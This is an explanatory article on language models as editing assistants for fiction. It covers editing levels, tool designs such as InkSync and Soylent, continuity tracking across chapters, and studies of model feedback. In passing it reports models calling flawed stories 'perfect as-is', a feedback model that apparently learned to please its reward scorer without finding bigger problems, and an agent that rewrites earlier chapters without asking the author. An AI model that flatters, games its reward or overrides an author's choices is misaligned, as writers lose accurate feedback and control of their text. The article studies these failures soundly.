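# Language models as editing assistants for fiction and long prose: designs, reliability and human reliance

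## Editing work and the places a model can enter it

Editing turns an author's draft into a text ready for readers. For a novel, it can range from writing a long letter about the plot to correcting a missing comma, and several people usually share the work. Since the early 2020s, large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have been able to do parts of this work. A model can point to weak passages, propose new wording, look for contradictions between chapters, or write a draft for someone else to revise. In hybrid editing, the model contributes edits, comments or drafts, and a human decides what the text will say. The result depends on how good the model's contributions are and how well the human tells the good ones from the bad.

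### Four levels of editing

The Editorial Freelancers Association (EFA), a body of more than 4,000 members, sorts editing into four types. In the EFA's *editorial services definitions*, developmental editors deal with content, organization and genre. Line editors work on the language and style of sentences and paragraphs. Copyeditors correct spelling, grammar, usage and punctuation, and prepare the style sheet, a list of decisions that keeps the manuscript consistent. Proofreaders check for typographical and formatting mistakes just before publication. A passage from an imaginary novel shows the difference:

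> Marta came into the kitchen very angrily, with anger in her green eyes. "Your late," she said. Tom told her he had sold the farm that morning. She was shocked, and then she went to bed.

A developmental editor would leave the spelling alone for now. Suppose the whole book has been building up to the sale of the farm. Here it goes by in one sentence of summary, and Marta goes to bed. The editor raises this in a revision letter, and the author writes the scene again:

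> Marta came into the kitchen very angrily, with anger in her green eyes. "Your late," she said. Tom put the buyer's cheque down on the table in front of her, and she looked at it for a long time without saying anything at all. "That was my fathers land," she said.

The line editor goes after the doubled anger and the slack in the long sentence:

> Marta came into the kitchen, her green eyes on the clock. "Your late," she said. Tom put the buyer's cheque on the table. She looked at it for a long time. "That was my fathers land."

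The copyeditor changes "Your" to "You're" and "fathers" to "father's", then queries the eye color, because the eyes were brown in chapter two. A statement that contradicts something the story has already established is called a continuity error. The proofreader works last, comparing the typeset page with the copyedited manuscript, and finds that the typesetter has dropped the final quotation mark.

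In real jobs, these kinds of editing overlap. A line editor would probably have fixed "Your" in passing, and Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* warn that people often use "copy editing" loosely for nearly all of them. In fiction, continuity falls under copy editing, though it may sound like a plot matter. Editors Canada includes the consistency of character names and relationships, and Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) includes physical characteristics, the timeline and the narrative voice. CIEP's *What is copyediting?* (2024) gives a pace of around 1,000 to 3,000 words an hour on straightforward text. At that pace, a 90,000-word novel takes 30 to 90 hours, which is an understandable reason to want a machine to do some of the work.

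Research covers these levels unevenly. In *Making the Write Connections*, Zhao, Masson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 papers on tools for creative writing and compared them with a questionnaire of 22 writers and several years of Reddit discussions. The writers wanted help with both surface corrections and large structural changes. The review found no papers on structural revision, and a second search turned up hypertext systems from the late 1980s.

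### One model, several jobs

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. A general-purpose model is trained for many tasks, and editing is only one possible use. People direct it with a prompt, which is the text they give it, usually an instruction and the passage or manuscript to edit. The same model can do a different job when the instruction changes, though the prompt changes nothing inside the model.

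In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) built a writing tool that used one model for both stylistic edits and criticism. The 17 emerging writers who used it could type any request to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or pick from a handful of ready-made prompts. These included prompts to rewrite a marked passage with richer imagery, to add detail, to insert dialogue, and to criticize the story and point out inconsistencies, citing passages and giving reasons. InkSync, an experimental text editor that Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) present in *Beyond the Chat*, likewise runs each of its four editing functions as a single prompt to one model, GPT-4 in their studies.

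Reusing one model saves a developer from training a separate one for every task, but it also makes it very tempting to assume, wrongly, that a good result on one task will carry over to the next. A model that catches every apostrophe error may still be very bad at noticing that chapter nine belongs where chapter three is.

### Who writes and who decides

In the setup closest to an ordinary spelling checker, the model suggests edits and the human decides whether to accept them. InkSync, for example, underlines a passage, shows a proposed replacement, and changes the text only if the author accepts it. Chat models tend to return a whole revised document, so the person has to find the changes before deciding on them. Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 professional workers about their editing habits. Most of those who used chat models merged the changes by hand, but 17% said they copied the whole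 new version.

A model can also comment and leave the rewriting to the human, which is the closest equivalent to a developmental editor's letter. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, gave short stories to eight general-purpose models and asked only for feedback, partly because this leaves the writer more control over the text. The model's wording enters the story only if the writer puts it there, but the writer does all the repair work, and a mistaken comment can lead them to rewrite a chapter that was fine.

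The model can also write the draft and leave the human to revise it. This is called post-editing, and translators have long used it to save time with machine translation. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried it on personal writing. Their 81 participants supplied details for pieces such as wedding vows or an apology letter, received a short draft from an OpenAI model, and revised it towards their own style. In post-editing, the model's wording stays in the text unless the human changes it, whereas in InkSync it stays out if the human does nothing.

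Human editors differ in much the same way. Parkin (2023), in *Developmental Editing*, describes some who only annotate a novelist's manuscript and others who change words, delete sentences and move whole sections. Tools can also combine these arrangements. The one that Chakrabarty and colleagues built starts with a model's draft of the writer's plot, then offers rewrites and criticism. Accepting or dismissing suggestions suits copyediting and line editing, where each fix sits in one place, and InkSync's designers steered the model away from edits that rewrite a whole paragraph. This arrangement is less suited to a criticism such as "this book starts forty pages too late," which gives the writer no obvious change to accept.

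The person using the model may be the author or may be editing someone else's text, and most studies test authors. Baumler and colleagues' participants worked from their own plans, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers from their own plots. The people who tested InkSync edited a text they had not written, but it was a template for a travel agency's sales email, with no author to object. An author who likes a suggestion that changes the meaning can keep it, but Editors Canada expects its members to avoid altering the intended meaning, and CIEP's *The role and purpose of the editorial profession* lists among its standards knowing when to "leave well enough alone". An editor may therefore need to ask the author about a suggestion that the author would be right to accept.

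### What researchers count

Acceptance rate is the share of the model's suggestions that the human accepts, but what counts as one suggestion varies. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 1,445 sessions of people writing stories and essays with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The tool showed five possible continuations at a time, and the researchers counted an acceptance when the writer picked one of them. Writers did so 72.3% of the time, yet they wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves because they asked for help only about a dozen times a session. A dismissed suggestion may still influence the text, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, a writer can take an idea from it without accepting it.

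Retention is the share of the model's wording that remains in the final text. It is easy to confuse with the share of the final text that the model wrote. If a model drafts 400 words and the editor keeps 300 and adds 700, retention is 75% and the model's share of the final text is 30%.

Edit distance measures how far apart two versions of a text are. The standard form, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, in characters or words, that turns one version into the other. It can understate or overstate human effort. Correcting Marta's eyes from "green" to "brown" counts as only three character edits, even though the editor had to remember a detail from chapter two. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives a scientific example, a temperature corrected from 273 K to 298 K, where a factual repair looks like a trivial edit. By contrast, moving a 100-word paragraph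 to another chapter, which the editor can do with one drag of the mouse, can count as 200 word edits (100 deletions and 100 insertions). *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) therefore borrows a method from file compression, which treats a moved block as a reused one. The resulting score tracked actual editing time closely, although *MindCopilot* objects that it still doesn't show which facts changed. Like any edit distance, it also can't show whether an edit made the text better or worse.

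Style similarity measures how similarly two texts are written, regardless of their content. Baumler and colleagues used LUAR, a program trained on texts by known authors to turn any text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author get similar lists. The score for two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which approaches 1 as the angle shrinks. The researchers can use this score to compare a post-edited text with the participant's unassisted writing and, separately, with the model's.

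Any similarity score needs a baseline. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about an O. Henry short story, with or without a suggestion from a model, and scored every answer for similarity in meaning to that suggestion. Answers averaged 0.676 among people who had seen the suggestion and 0.642 among people who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even the answers written without the suggestion scored high because everyone was writing about the same story.

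Overreliance means accepting suggestions that make the text worse or less accurate. Welzel and Vincent distinguish it from adoption, their term for how closely a text follows the model's, which may be harmless or even desirable. They had checked their suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so their experiment could measure adoption but not whether people would accept factual errors. To detect overreliance, someone has to judge each suggestion independently of the person who accepted it. This is easy for an apostrophe, but two good editors may disagree about a line edit, so researchers need several judges.

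Without such judgments, an acceptance rate can be very misleading. Suppose two editors review the same 100 suggestions from a model, of which 60 would help the text and 40 would harm it.

| | Helpful suggestions accepted (of 60) | Harmful suggestions accepted (of 40) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 50 (83%) | 10 (25%) | 60% |
| Editor B | 36 (60%) | 24 (60%) | 60% |

Both editors accept 60% of the suggestions, so a log of clicks would show no difference between them. But B accepts the same share of helpful and harmful edits, and would do as well on average by accepting each one at random with a 60% probability. If each helpful edit counts as plus one and each harmful edit as minus one, A improves the text by 40 points and B by 12. Accepting all hundred unread would have improved it by 20, so B's review was worse than no review on this scoring. Equal weights are a simplification,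 because one edit that spoils the ending can matter more than thirty comma corrections. The acceptance rate also depends on the quality of the model. If 95 suggestions in 100 were helpful, a careful editor would accept about 95%, and so would a careless one who had stopped reading.

### Which studies can answer which question

Researchers test whether a model finds the faults in a story by planting some. Rashkin and colleagues made three damaged versions of each of 326 short stories: one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, one with a sentence missing, and one machine-translated into German and back ten times. They could then check the model's comments against the known damage. The method's weakness is that a swapped sentence in a very short story is very different from a middle section that drags in a novel.

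Planted faults don't measure the quality of a rewrite, so researchers ask professional writers and editors to judge machine edits, often alongside human edits of the same passage. Controlled experiments study the people who receive the edits. When researchers randomly assign suggestions, a difference in what people accept or write is evidence that the suggestions caused it. If the researchers also know which suggestions are bad, they can distinguish an editor like A from one like B. Post-editing experiments can show how much of a model's draft, and of its style, remains after a human edits it.

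Studies of professional writers have less of that control, but they show what people do with a tool on work they care about. They usually have few participants. Surveys, usage logs and reported cases from publishing have a much wider scope. They can show how common the practice is and what has gone wrong in public, but they seldom include a judgment of each suggestion, and A and B would look the same in most of them.

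## How editing tools are assembled from a general-purpose model

Software was splitting editing into small jobs for people well before language models could do them. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. When one worker got a whole editing task, roughly 30% of the results were poor. One worker shortened the title *Of Mice and Men* to *Of Mice*, another replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row, and another fixed only one typo in a paragraph full of errors.

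Soylent therefore divides the work into three stages, called find, fix and verify. Here is a sentence from chapter nineteen of the imaginary novel about Marta and Tom:

> Marta took the key from the drawer, and it's weight surprised her.

In the find stage, up to ten workers mark phrases that need attention, such as "it's weight", and the program keeps any phrase that at least 20% of them marked. In the fix stage, three to five workers see the whole paragraph but can edit only the text around that phrase. In the verify stage, three to five new workers vote on the proposed fixes. Bernstein and colleagues separated finding from fixing because a worker who does both tends to pick the easiest error. The separation also lets the program group fixes for the same problem and offer them to the writer as alternatives.

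Of 126 suggestions for shortening a text, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters caught only 19 of those, and they rejected 15 good suggestions. Workers who couldn't see each other's edits also made cuts that didn't match. For example, one worker cut a parenthetical remark from a sentence and another cut the main phrase.

This is a much bigger problem in fiction, where a new ending may need a new beginning. In *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2017), a crowd revised six-scene stories by first choosing a goal. Workers wrote critiques, each with a "what if" suggestion, and other workers voted on which suggestion to pursue. Ten workers then voted on which scenes had to change. The program unlocked every scene with at least four votes, and workers rewrote those scenes in order with the goal displayed. On six drafts with known narrative problems, this process repaired faults of plot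 and character, while a crowd that passed each draft from worker to worker for improvement concentrated on spelling and grammar.

A model can take over any of these jobs, because each one already consists of a written instruction and a piece of text. Some pipelines use one prompt to find problems and another to fix them. InkSync, the editor by Laban and colleagues, gets both the problems and the fixes from a single reply.

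### From a prompt to a change on the page

InkSync's four functions differ in who starts them and how much text they cover. Writers use Chat to make requests about the whole document, Comment to request a change to a marked span, and Brainstorm to get three to five rephrasings of a marked span. Markers run automatically in the background, and each looks for one kind of problem, such as typos or informal wording. Writers can add their own markers by giving a name and a description, so a novelist could add one for characters who "begin to" do things instead of doing them.

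Each function's prompt contains a description of the job, the current text, the writer's request if there is one, the designers' rules and three short examples. The model has to reply in JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields that other software can process. For Marta's sentence, the typo marker might produce this record:

```
{
  "original_text": "it's weight surprised her",
  "replace_text": "its weight surprised her",
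  "component": "marker_TYPO",
  "new_info": "0"
}
```

InkSync first searches the draft for the text to be replaced and discards the edit if it finds no exact match. This removes edits in which the model has misquoted the writer, as well as edits that no longer fit because the writer kept typing while the model worked. If she has changed "surprised" to "startled", for example, InkSync records the suggestion as dismissed. In early trials, about 2–5% of GPT-4's replies were not valid JSON. When this happens, the user gets an error message and has to try again.

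An exact match proves that the quoted words exist, but they may appear in several places, and by default InkSync marks only the first. That is harmless in a 200-word email, but "she said nothing" might occur thirty times in a novel, and the edit could easily land in the wrong chapter. A tool for novels needs either a longer quotation or a location alongside the quotation. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes one such format for agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a search function. These agents revise non-fiction reports, and each edit has a type (delete, insert or modify), a section and a short verbatim quotation that fixes the exact place.

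The prompt in that paper also forbids any change beyond the listed edits, but this works only if the model follows that instruction. According to the paper's title, such agents are "Unreliable at Multi-turn Report Revision". In InkSync, the software, not the model, makes the replacement, so accepting the suggested "its" can't alter the next paragraph.

InkSync compares the old and new text word by word and shows deletions struck out in red and insertions in green. For example, the writer sees "it's" crossed out beside "its", with a few words of context, and clicks to accept or dismiss the change. If two suggestions cover the same words, only the newer one appears, so a later stylistic suggestion can hide an earlier correction. Chat also has an "Accept All" button, which lets writers accept edits without reviewing each one.

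In InkSync, the writer mostly chooses which function to use. In *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating model makes that choice. When a writer stops typing for a moment, the model uses the text and the recent pauses, deletions and cursor movements to estimate whether she is, for example, generating ideas or revising. It then chooses up to three of fourteen specialized agents, which prepare suggestions in the background. In a test with ten people writing short stories, participants engaged more with the suggestions when the system used their behavior as well as the text. However, greater engagement doesn't show that the suggestions were better, and a writer who pauses may be thinking rather than looking for help.

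### Checking what an edit adds

Suppose the writer asks Chat to make Marta's sentence more vivid, and the model proposes "Marta took the iron key from the drawer". If the writer hasn't already described the key as iron in the draft, the model should set the new-information flag to 1. InkSync then warns that the edit contains "new unverified information" and adds a "Verify" button. When the writer clicks it, the model writes search-engine queries. The writer then looks up the answer and labels the edit as verified, incorrect or not sure.

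Once the writer accepts an edit, its colors disappear and she may forget where the words came from. A separate audit view therefore highlights all surviving text from the model, in yellow if it added information and in grey if it didn't. Someone else, such as a copyeditor, could use this view to see that the iron was the model's idea and ask the writer about it.

Laban and colleagues checked the flag on edits from their user studies, which used short sales emails. From more than 12,000 edits, they drew 100 that GPT-4 had flagged as adding information and 100 that it hadn't, then labelled them by hand with the flags hidden. The labels matched the flags on 195 of the 200 edits (97.5%). The five disagreements were borderline cases, such as a "gastronomic adventure" in a travel email.

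Flagging new information is easier than judging whether it is true, because the model only has to compare the replacement with the draft, and both are in the prompt. To judge a claim about a restaurant in Paris, for example, it would need facts that may be missing from its training data, out of date or wrong. The model therefore flags the new information and leaves the writer to judge whether it is true.

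Fiction makes both steps harder. The model needs the whole book to decide whether "iron" is new. If the prompt contains only chapter nineteen, the model may wrongly flag the word even though chapter two described the key as iron. A search engine can help check the railway timetable in a historical novel, but not the details of Marta's key. The flag also covers only additions, so a cut that removes a necessary clue would produce no warning.

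Marta's sentence has her taking the key from the drawer, but in chapter four Tom moved it to the flour tin while she was out. Neither edit fixes this worse error, and the typo marker would correct only the apostrophe.

### Bringing the earlier chapters to the sentence

To detect the mistake, the model needs information from chapter four while it works on chapter nineteen. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) describes three ways to summarize a book with a model. A program can split the book into segments, summarize each one and merge the summaries level by level. It can keep one running summary and update it after every segment. If the book fits within the limit, the program can give the model the whole text at once.

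A running summary keeps growing, so the program periodically has the model shorten it. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) prints a prompt for this step that sets a word limit, asks the model to keep key events and motivations, and tells it to "Remove insignificant details that do not add much to the overall story line." In chapter four, a key in a flour tin looks like such a detail. If the summary drops it, no later check that relies on the summary can catch the error in chapter nineteen.

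*BooookScore* (2023) found that omissions were the most common error in book summaries by models of that time. Running summaries had 7.3 missing or unclear details about a person, object or place per hundred sentences, compared with 3.7 in merged ones. Merging produced fewer errors of every type except inconsistencies, which is a drawback for checking continuity.

The alternative is to store the story as separate entries. Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative World Model*, describe such a system from the audio-fiction company Pocket FM. After each finished chapter, a model extracts records of characters, relationships, objects, secrets and unfulfilled promises. Each record includes its source chapter and the passage that supports it. For Marta's novel, an entry might look like this:

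> **Object:** key. **Location:** flour tin. **Valid from:** chapter 4. **Evidence:** "Tom pushed the key down into the flour."

The record keeps the old location as history, so the system can still look up where the key was in chapter two, which is useful for flashbacks.

A record of facts alone would cause false alarms. If Marta goes to the drawer in chapter ten to look for the key, there is no error, because she doesn't know Tom moved it. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) handles this by storing each character's beliefs separately from the facts of the story world. In its very similar example, one character puts a key in a drawer, another moves it into a hollow book, and the first still believes it is in the drawer. With both kinds of record, a checker can accept the sentence where Marta looks in the drawer and query the one where she finds the key there.

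An editing tool also has to update its record when the book changes. *MUSE* (2026), a system for serial fiction, leaves published chapters as they are and applies corrections only to future ones, but a novelist revising a draft can still rewrite earlier chapters. When someone edits a chapter, the Pocket FM system extracts that chapter's records again and invalidates later links that depended on the old version. Without this step, the tool would check later chapters against an outdated version of the edited chapter.

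Extraction can also fail, particularly where the prose is indirect. If chapter four reads only "Tom put it where nobody had baked since his mother died", the model may not record a new location for the key.

### Finding the right entry

The record of a long novel can itself become too long for the prompt, so the tool has to retrieve the relevant part. The simplest method cuts the chapters into passages and ranks them by how closely they match a query in wording or meaning. A search for "key" and "drawer" may well return chapter two, where the key was in the drawer, and miss the passage where Tom moves it, because that passage says "it" instead of "key". Saifullah and colleagues instead search their stored records, then follow links from the best matches to related characters, objects and events.

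One study tested several methods on five serialized books of 50 chapters each. For every method, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same 176 questions from the material that method supplied. Each question required evidence from at least two chapters.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the chapters that contain the answer | 100% |
| Stored records retrieved for the question | 89.8% |
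| All earlier chapters in full | 85.2% |
| The whole stored record, cut to fit | 35.8% |
| Passages found by search | 17.6% |

The fourth row is the most useful for a tool builder. The full record was too long to fit, and the part that fitted covered only about the first three chapters. This method failed on 101 questions where retrieval succeeded, and in 84 of them the answer had been extracted into the record but was in the part that was cut off. The bottom row needs some caution because the researchers had removed every question that a single best-matching passage could answer, which tilts the test against passage search. The difference between retrieved records and all earlier chapters was not statistically significant.

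The test also gave the model a question each time. An editing tool gets only Marta's sentence and has to come up with "where is the key?" itself, along with similar questions about everything else in the chapter.

A model that checks a whole book in one pass may miss contradictions. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a model list the contradictions in machine-written stories of different lengths. The number it listed per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000. They attribute the drop to the model failing to list every contradiction in such long texts, not to better stories. To fix this, they asked only for contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still giving the model all the earlier text as evidence. An editing tool could work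 through a novel this way, about 10,000 words at a time, but it would need many more calls to the model.

### What longer inputs and agents change

Many 2026 models can take in a whole novel, so a tool no longer has to summarize it first. The earlier chapters in the Pocket FM test typically came to about 80,000 tokens, and Opus 4.8 accepted them all. But it answered 85% of the questions when given the full text and 100% when given only the relevant chapters, so it was missing information in the full text. *FABLES* (2024) had already found that models left key information out of book summaries even when they had the entire book. They also gave too much weight to the back matter, such as the author's biography.

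Commercial tools may set much lower limits than the models they use. In Sudowrite, a fiction-writing program, writers can link their chapters in order so that features such as Write and Draft receive the earlier ones as context (Sudowrite, *Chapter Continuity*). In its changelog, Sudowrite (2025) put the limit at 25 previous chapters or 20,000 words. If each chapter is 4,000 words, that is five chapters, so a feature working on chapter nineteen would not receive chapter four. The program also has a Story Bible, a set of fields about the story that stays visible across all the documents in a project. According to Sudowrite, writers can fill in any section by hand, in as much detail as they like. A writer could record the flour tin there, but one who remembers to do so is less likely to make the mistake.

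Agents can look up earlier text as they work. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, writes novels instead of editing them, but the same tools would be useful for editing. The model can read any earlier chapter, search all of them, and replace an exact span in the current chapter or an earlier one. It may use the replacement tool only to fix factual and continuity errors, not to polish style. After each chapter, the model also updates a structured record of the characters, past events and plot setups that are still unresolved.

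Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent's memory with a running summary in stories of 100,000 words. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, NSTAgent's stories had 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words and the running-summary stories had 11.8. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 7.2 and 9.4, although the two methods were about equal at 10,000 words. Another DeepSeek model counted the contradictions, and all the novels were machine-written, so the figures are better evidence of how the two kinds of memory compare than of how many errors a tool would find in a human manuscript. In a separate test at 20,000 words, removing either the record or the tools for looking back increased the number of contradictions.

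DeepSeek's model often read and searched earlier chapters, while Luna rarely searched and relied mostly on the record. This difference could determine whether the agent mentions the flour tin when it checks Marta's sentence. If the tin isn't in the record, the agent has to search for the key to find it, but a woman taking a key from a drawer gives it no obvious reason to search.

NSTAgent also makes its corrections without asking anyone. In hybrid editing, that would take a decision away from the author, because she could fix the inconsistency in at least two ways. Marta could take the key from the flour tin, or Tom could leave it in the drawer in chapter four. The author may also want no repair, if chapter twenty-five will reveal that Tom secretly put the key back. A tool can instead show her both passages without changing either.

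### Tools that only comment

Some tools are designed to always stop there. They don't need to write replacement text or insert it, but they still have to point to the right place, or the writer will spend a long time looking for it.

*PORTRAYAL* (Hoque, Kraus and colleagues, 2023) leaves even the criticism to the writer. The program extracts each character's actions, speech, emotions and appearance from a draft and displays them in a grid, with a row for each character and a column for each chapter. Clicking a cell opens the chapter sentence by sentence. Twelve people used it for a week, of whom four were creative writers, four were literary scholars and four were both. Some writers discovered that they had favored one group of characters, such as the women, without meaning to.

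A chart like this can't spoil a sentence, because it doesn't write any. It can still be wrong, for instance if the program attributes Tom's dialogue to Marta, but the writer can click through to the text and check. She also has to decide for herself whether an empty row in the middle of the book is a fault or an absence that makes sense in the story, such as a character going to sea.

### Letting one model edit another

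Models can also revise a story without a human, with one model writing, a second criticizing, and the first trying again. Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, simulated this for a board game in which children aged three to six choose the ingredients of a story. A small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote stories from about 1,000 combinations of ingredients. Five models, including Gemma 2, acted as editors. In each of five rounds, the editor scored the story against a checklist and explained its score, and the writer then produced a new version.

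The average score rose with every editor, and the biggest gain came with the first revision. With Llama 3.1 as editor, the score rose from 65% to 79% after one revision and reached 89% in the fifth round. Taken at face value, these results suggest that one or two rounds of criticism provide most of the benefit.

But only the editor models scored the stories, and their checklist was narrow. It covered whether the story included and clearly described the chosen protagonist, setting, mood, object and activity, plus a surprise guest. A dull story that did this could score very well. From the second round on, the editor's prompt also contained the previous version, the editor's earlier criticism and the question "Is the new story an improvement over the previous one?" The editor therefore knew which version was the revision and was judging whether the writer had followed its advice. Soylent's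 designers had barred workers from voting on their own fixes for a similar reason.

The highest final score, 91%, came when Gemma 2 edited its own stories. Models can favor their own writing. Valdivia and Burelli raise this possibility but, after looking through examples, believe the checklist limited the effect. Two professional story writers and one of the game's designers reviewed some of the results and thought the loop made the stories more coherent and more faithful to the children's choices. This is encouraging, but the review was small and preliminary. A better test would give readers the first and last versions in random order, without the scores, and ask which they prefer.

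The loop also lacks the protection that InkSync gives a writer's text. The writer model is instructed to write a story that addresses the criticism, so every round can change every sentence. This hardly matters for a bedtime story assembled from game tiles, but a novelist who wanted only an apostrophe corrected could find other sentences in the chapter changed too.

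## Tests of whether models find the faults in a story

None of these designs helps if the model doesn't notice the fault. Tests with planted faults measure whether it does.

### Good advice about a smaller problem

Rashkin and colleagues introduced faults into 326 stories that averaged about 60 words. In one story, a family on vacation in Italy asks a stranger to take a group photograph. The stranger agrees, and it becomes their favorite picture of the trip. In the translated version, "They obliged" became "You hesitated". Another version swaps two sentences, so the family has its favorite picture before the stranger agrees to take it. A third version omits a sentence.

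Eight models commented on all the stories, damaged and undamaged. They were BLOOMZ, Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 in two sizes each, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people judged each of 1,920 comments. They first wrote their own feedback, which made them read the story properly. Then they judged whether following the model's advice would improve the story and whether it would fix the biggest problem. For damaged stories, they also saw the original and judged whether the advice would undo the damage. A score of 1 means yes and 0 means no.

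| Model | Improves the story | Fixes the biggest problem | Repairs the planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| BLOOMZ 176B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Apart from BLOOMZ, these models usually gave advice worth following, but it was often about something minor. A model may sensibly suggest describing the Italian square in more detail, for example, but fail to point out that the events are in the wrong order. People more often commented on spelling, grammar and coherence, or found nothing wrong, while the models more often suggested changing the style or adding or cutting information.

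The repair score also varied with the kind of damage, averaging 0.58 across all eight models for the translated stories, 0.38 for the swapped ones and 0.37 for those with a missing sentence. A model can spot the odd wording left by translation one sentence at a time. Because a swap leaves every sentence correct, the model has to follow the events to find it, which is closer to what a developmental editor does.

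Surprisingly, when the researchers asked for the single problem in the text, the comments scored only 0.44 for fixing the biggest one, compared with 0.72 when they asked for a bulleted list, with a checklist of possible problems. A list probably does better partly because it has more chances to include the right item. The writer still has to work out which item that is, and the score doesn't measure this work.

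### Misplaced praise

Every prompt also told the model to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if it found no problems. Rashkin and colleagues measured the precision of this verdict:

> precision = "perfect" verdicts on undamaged stories ÷ all "perfect" verdicts

Each model was scored on the share of its "perfect" verdicts that went to stories the researchers had not damaged. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that gave the verdict at random would score 0.25. GPT-3.5 scored 0.29 and GPT-4 scored 0.40. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.52, so nearly half of its "perfect" verdicts were wrong.

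Precision doesn't show how often a model gives praise. GPT-3.5 called 43% of the stories perfect, GPT-4 25% and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 7%. Combining the two figures gives roughly these results for every 1,000 stories:

| Model | "Perfect" verdicts | On the 250 undamaged stories | On the 750 damaged stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 430 | 125 | 305 |
| GPT-4 | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70 | 36 | 34 |

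GPT-3.5 praised half of the undamaged stories and 41% of the damaged ones, so its praise was almost useless for judging whether a story was sound. Gemini rarely gave false reassurance, but it criticized about six in seven undamaged stories, so a writer who keeps revising until such a model has no criticism may be revising for a very long time. The criticism isn't necessarily wrong, since a sound story can often be improved. However, raters scored the models' advice lower for improving undamaged stories (0.63) than for improving translated ones (0.77).

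Some of the praise was also more justified than the precision score suggests. When a model called a story perfect even though a sentence was missing, the raters agreed 42% of the time. The vacation story, for example, would lose very little without "They obliged". The raters also disagreed a lot with each other about which stories were good enough.

Misplaced praise is harder for a writer to catch than mistaken criticism, because criticism usually points to something in the text that she can check, and a comment like "perfect as-is" does not.

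### Training a model to give better feedback

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, also used the raters' answers to train three small scoring models. Each predicts how people would rate a comment on one quality: priority (whether it addresses the biggest problem), specificity (whether it fits only this story) or actionability (whether following it would improve the story). The average of the three scores is the comment's reward.

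In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to write ideal answers for the model to copy. Here the model writes eight comments on the same story, and the program compares each comment's score with the average of the eight. If the average is 0.80, training makes a comment that scored 0.92 more likely and one that scored 0.70 less likely.

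Stahl and colleagues trained three small open models this way, on stories ranging from the 60-word ones to pieces averaging about 735 words. Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 600 comments on a scale of 1 to 5. The comments came from three versions of Gemma 2 9B and from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model without this training.

| Model | Priority | Actionability | Constructiveness overall |
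|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, rewarded for all three qualities | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, rewarded for actionability only | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training made the feedback more constructive, but the full reward barely changed its priority, which human raters scored at 4.23 before training and 4.24 after. The scoring model's priority score, however, rose from 0.67 to 0.93 on the 60-word stories. The scorer for priority was the least accurate of the three, with a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for specificity. Gemma probably learned to write comments that score well without getting better at finding the biggest problem. Rewarding only actionability worked better even on priority, perhaps because a concrete repair tends to concern something that matters.

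The reward also doesn't measure accuracy, so a comment that misstates the plot could still score well. Raters gave one of the two lowest overall scores to 7.5% of the comments from the fully trained version and 14.6% of those from untrained Gemma, so training didn't produce more bad comments. Nobody revised a story using the comments to see whether it improved.

### Planting a contradiction

Continuity is easier to score than general feedback because a contradiction involves two specific places in the text. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) defines a continuity error as a statement *φ* in *F*, the set of statements that hold in the story, such that the rest of *F* implies not-*φ*. The implication can also rely on the reader's ordinary knowledge. If Marta buries her father in chapter one, a phone call from him in chapter six is an error even if the book never states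 that dead people can't make calls.

To plant such an error, a program has a model divide a story into three acts and list the facts that the first act establishes. Suppose one of them is that Marta can't read. The model rewrites the whole story as if she could, so that in the third act she reads the contract for the farm. The program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. A model checks that the altered lines contradict the opening. At least three people then check again, and they accepted about 70% of the results.

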